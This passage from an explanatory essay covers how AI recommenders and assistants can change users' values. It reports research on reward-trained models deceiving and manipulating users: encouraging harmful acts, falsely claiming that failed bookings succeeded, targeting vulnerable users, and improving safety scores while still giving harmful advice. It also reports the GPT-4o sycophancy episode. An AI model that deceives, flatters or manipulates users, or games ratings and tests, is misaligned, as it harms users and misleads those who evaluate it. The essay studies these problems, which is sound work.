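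Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is up and energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would side with the earlier Bob, as he normally is, but with the later Diana. A rule based only on the numbers can't do both, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

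### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose judgement the system should serve. In the table, Bob starts out normal.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converted | Rewards making people easier to please |
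| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converted, even in a single step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Holds people to views they may outgrow |
| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have had at each step without the system | Left alone | Can't aim for anything better than the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how it develops | Left alone | Forbids good influence as well as bad |
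| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Left alone | Can favour clickbait, and is poor at tasks that need planning |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person the system could produce | Left alone | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

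Several of these objectives protect Bob only because he starts out normal. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, a system maximising initial reward would keep him one, and if he began to doubt his beliefs, it would steer him back towards them. Retraining the system on his latest views might not help, since by then he would ask for more of the same.

Serving someone's original wishes can also change the person who had them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that judges everything by this ambition will push him into poetry. He then finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still judges by his original ambition. Under the natural shifts notion, the assistant would instead judge by what Derek would have wanted without its influence. This leads to the same mistake, since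 without the assistant he would still want to be a poet.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a course of action only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the courses that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes, because the normal Bob loses 110 points each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory instead of leaving him alone. Only doing nothing passes in Diana's case too, so her trainer could never nudge her.

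A designer can't avoid this problem by working out from Bob's behaviour alone what he truly wants underneath his changing opinions. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal proof that nobody can infer from a person's behaviour both what they prefer and how rational they are without making assumptions about what is good for people. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose. Similarly, Bob's clicks on conspiracy theories could show what he values or only what he finds hard to resist.

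These examples show that a good objective would need information that the numbers don't include, though they don't prove that every possible objective must fail. Diana may have hired the trainer and asked it to ignore her excuses, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his mind about the Moon landing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to represent people's wishes about how they are influenced. That is a serious omission if, as argued in the previous section, how a change comes about is often the best guide to whether it is harmful.

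The model also treats a new belief, a passing mood and a new value as the same kind of change, so it isn't specifically about value drift. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wants are changing, usually in acceptable ways and without any theory of whose judgement counts.

### Training assistants on approval

Developers build an AI assistant by training a language model on a vast amount of text, then adjusting it using people's judgements. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward. People judge an answer after reading it, so the training rewards any answer that wins them over, even by flattering them or leaving something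 out.

The best-known result is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how much further the problem might go if companies trained assistants directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free and plentiful, like clicks.

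They took a small language model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
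- **Booking.** The booking system failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
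- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by assuming that most users would reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement to do harm, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them, so an average over all users would barely have shown the harm.

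The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to stop harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data. The examples did, however, improve the model's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings and led it to talk users out of their trips instead.

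Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users in these experiments to be exploitable, and they admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. The model was also far weaker than current assistants. Training it to look up to ten steps ahead didn't make it significantly more harmful, possibly because the training became unstable. In most settings, the model took advantage of wishes users already had. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, because the model got better ratings by changing what users did.

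### The GPT-4o update

A real assistant went wrong in a similar but milder way in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory does so in general.

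OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' positive response and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the release had been a mistake, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

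This is unusually good evidence about a real system because OpenAI, which built it, has explained what went wrong. But the explanation is the company's own, and OpenAI called it an early assessment. OpenAI also released several changes together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But Bob is also satisfied in the long term. A company that measures satisfaction after a year will also count users who are satisfied because the assistant has changed what they want.

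### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophantic answers affect people. They first tested 11 language models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

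The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of chat with an AI model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' answers, compared with the disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

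| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with advice supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed source made a significant difference to these judgements, although participants trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

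Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% better. In the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic model with similar questions. Companies that train on ratings or aim for return visits would therefore tend to make their models more sycophantic without intending to.

The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people more apologetic. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. The researchers also asked about only one conflict, straight after one conversation. A man who decides not to apologise to his sister may care about her as much as before but believe she was at fault.

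### Looking for changed values in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Software based on Claude classified the conversations so nobody had to read them.

"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. It uses Schwartz's account of values, as does much of the research on feeds. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the paper mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who keeps asking whether her boyfriend is a bad person, and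 accepts every verdict, is using the assistant's values in place of her own.

Severe potential was rare. Severe potential for distorting beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, the most common use. Around one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. Such users aren't necessarily the ones who would reward harmful advice, but at that rate a vulnerable minority like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation seems plausible.

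Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, users had done something they then regretted, such as sending a message the assistant had written, and some of them said "It wasn't me." The researchers found no case of a distorted value judgement.

That last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method depended on people recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would probably approve of the new ones, and a gradual change wouldn't show up in any single conversation. The classifications are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human rating, but there were only four levels, from none to severe.

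In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than usual when users had acted or made value judgements in ways they regretted. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

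Finally, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They invented 360 conversations designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed how common disempowering answers were. Careful training had apparently removed most of the bias in users' ratings, but it hadn't produced a model that reliably favours answers that protect people's independence.

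### How similar are assistants to feeds?

Cheng and colleagues end by saying that social media has taught us to look beyond immediate user satisfaction. The comparison is fair for training signals. A thumbs-up, like a click, is a quick reaction that a company can collect by the million, and it rewards some things that people wouldn't choose on reflection.

A company that sells subscriptions to an AI assistant has less reason to keep people talking than an advertising-funded feed has to keep them scrolling. The feed earns more when people stay longer, while a subscriber pays the same for one question as for a whole evening of conversation, and the evening costs the company more in computing. The company still wants subscribers to renew, though, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were keener to return to the model that agreed with them. A company that sold advertising alongside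 its assistant's answers would have much the same incentive as a feed.

Stated aims differ too, but they offer limited protection. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions, and its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy before the April update. Facebook set out to promote meaningful interactions between friends. In both cases, optimising a measurable signal had effects that went against the stated aim.

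Assistants are easier to test than feeds in one respect, because anyone can ask a model a question and read its answer, whereas nobody outside a social media company can see what a million feeds contain. This may be partly why OpenAI noticed its mistake within days, while Facebook took two years to cut the weight on reshares. But OpenAI's mistake was flattery, which people can notice at once. If an assistant slowly made its users care less about other people's opinions, no single answer would look strange, and a short A/B test would probably miss the change, just as it would on a feed.

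An assistant may also have more influence over each person than a feed does, because it can write a new argument for one user based on what that user has just revealed, while a feed can only choose among things other people have made. But an assistant can also ask what the user wants and why, which a feed almost never does. Assistants usually don't show people a public score, so they have no close equivalent to value capture by likes and followers.

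### Misaligned AI or ordinary business?

Some researchers regard social media feeds as an early case of misaligned AI. On this view, engineers gave learning software a simple goal, and the software optimised for it on a huge scale, with results nobody had asked for. Russell's argument about predictable users is a strong version of this view. Carroll and colleagues make the more modest claim that their theory would predict clickbait and sycophancy. If these researchers are right, feeds show what more capable systems might do with equally crude goals.

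A sceptic could answer that feeds mainly show what companies do when their profits depend on attention. Newspapers put murders on the front page long before ranking models existed. Franklin and colleagues point out that platforms design commercial recommender systems to serve their own interests. Facebook's decision to weaken its "bad for the world" model after the model reduced visits is consistent with this. On this view, the software did what its owner wanted, and the conflict was between the owner and the users.

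The two sides partly disagree about whose aims the software should match. YouTube's misleading thumbnails and the GPT-4o update were failures for the companies as well as for users, and both companies reversed course. These are better examples of misalignment than Facebook's decision, which commercial incentives explain well enough.

The problem might remain even if the company cared only about its users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform tries to make people happy and fails. In Carroll and colleagues' examples, even a perfectly kind designer would have to decide which Bob to serve. So profit can't be the whole explanation, though it helps explain why companies leave some known problems in place.

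The stronger version of the misalignment view goes beyond the evidence. It assumes that systems change people because doing so helps them meet their objective, which researchers have shown only in simulations. Feeds also differ from the AI systems that people fear losing control of, because engineers can change the ranking whenever they like. X changed its ranking weights repeatedly in 2026 without the software preventing it.

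### Objectives that don't reward changing people

Each explanation suggests different remedies. If commercial incentives are the main problem, better formulas won't help much, because companies will choose the profitable ones. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release, because they doubt market forces will reduce it. If the problem is the objective itself, even a well-regulated company needs to know what to optimise for.

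Optimising over a longer horizon isn't enough, because it gives a system more time to benefit from changing people. Replacing one kind of approval with another isn't enough either. Williams and colleagues suspect that models can also manipulate paid raters and AI judges, though a model usually knows less about them and so can't tailor its approach to each one.

Limiting how a system may influence people would be safer than searching for a perfect measure of what they want. For example, someone could tell her trainer in advance when to ignore what she says, and change those instructions on a day when she isn't tired. Similarly, an AI assistant could ask before trying to change a user's mind about what matters, and explain its reasons when it does. Such limits wouldn't help with influence that nobody notices, not even the designers, so companies would still have to check for it.

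Goodhart's law applies to those checks too. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, safety training improved the test scores of a model that was still giving harmful advice to exploitable users. A company that wanted to know whether its assistant was changing people's values could give a questionnaire to new users and to a comparison group, then repeat it a year later. It would have to report results for vulnerable users separately, since an average could hide changes in their values. It would also have to keep the answers out of training, or the assistant might learn to influence them.
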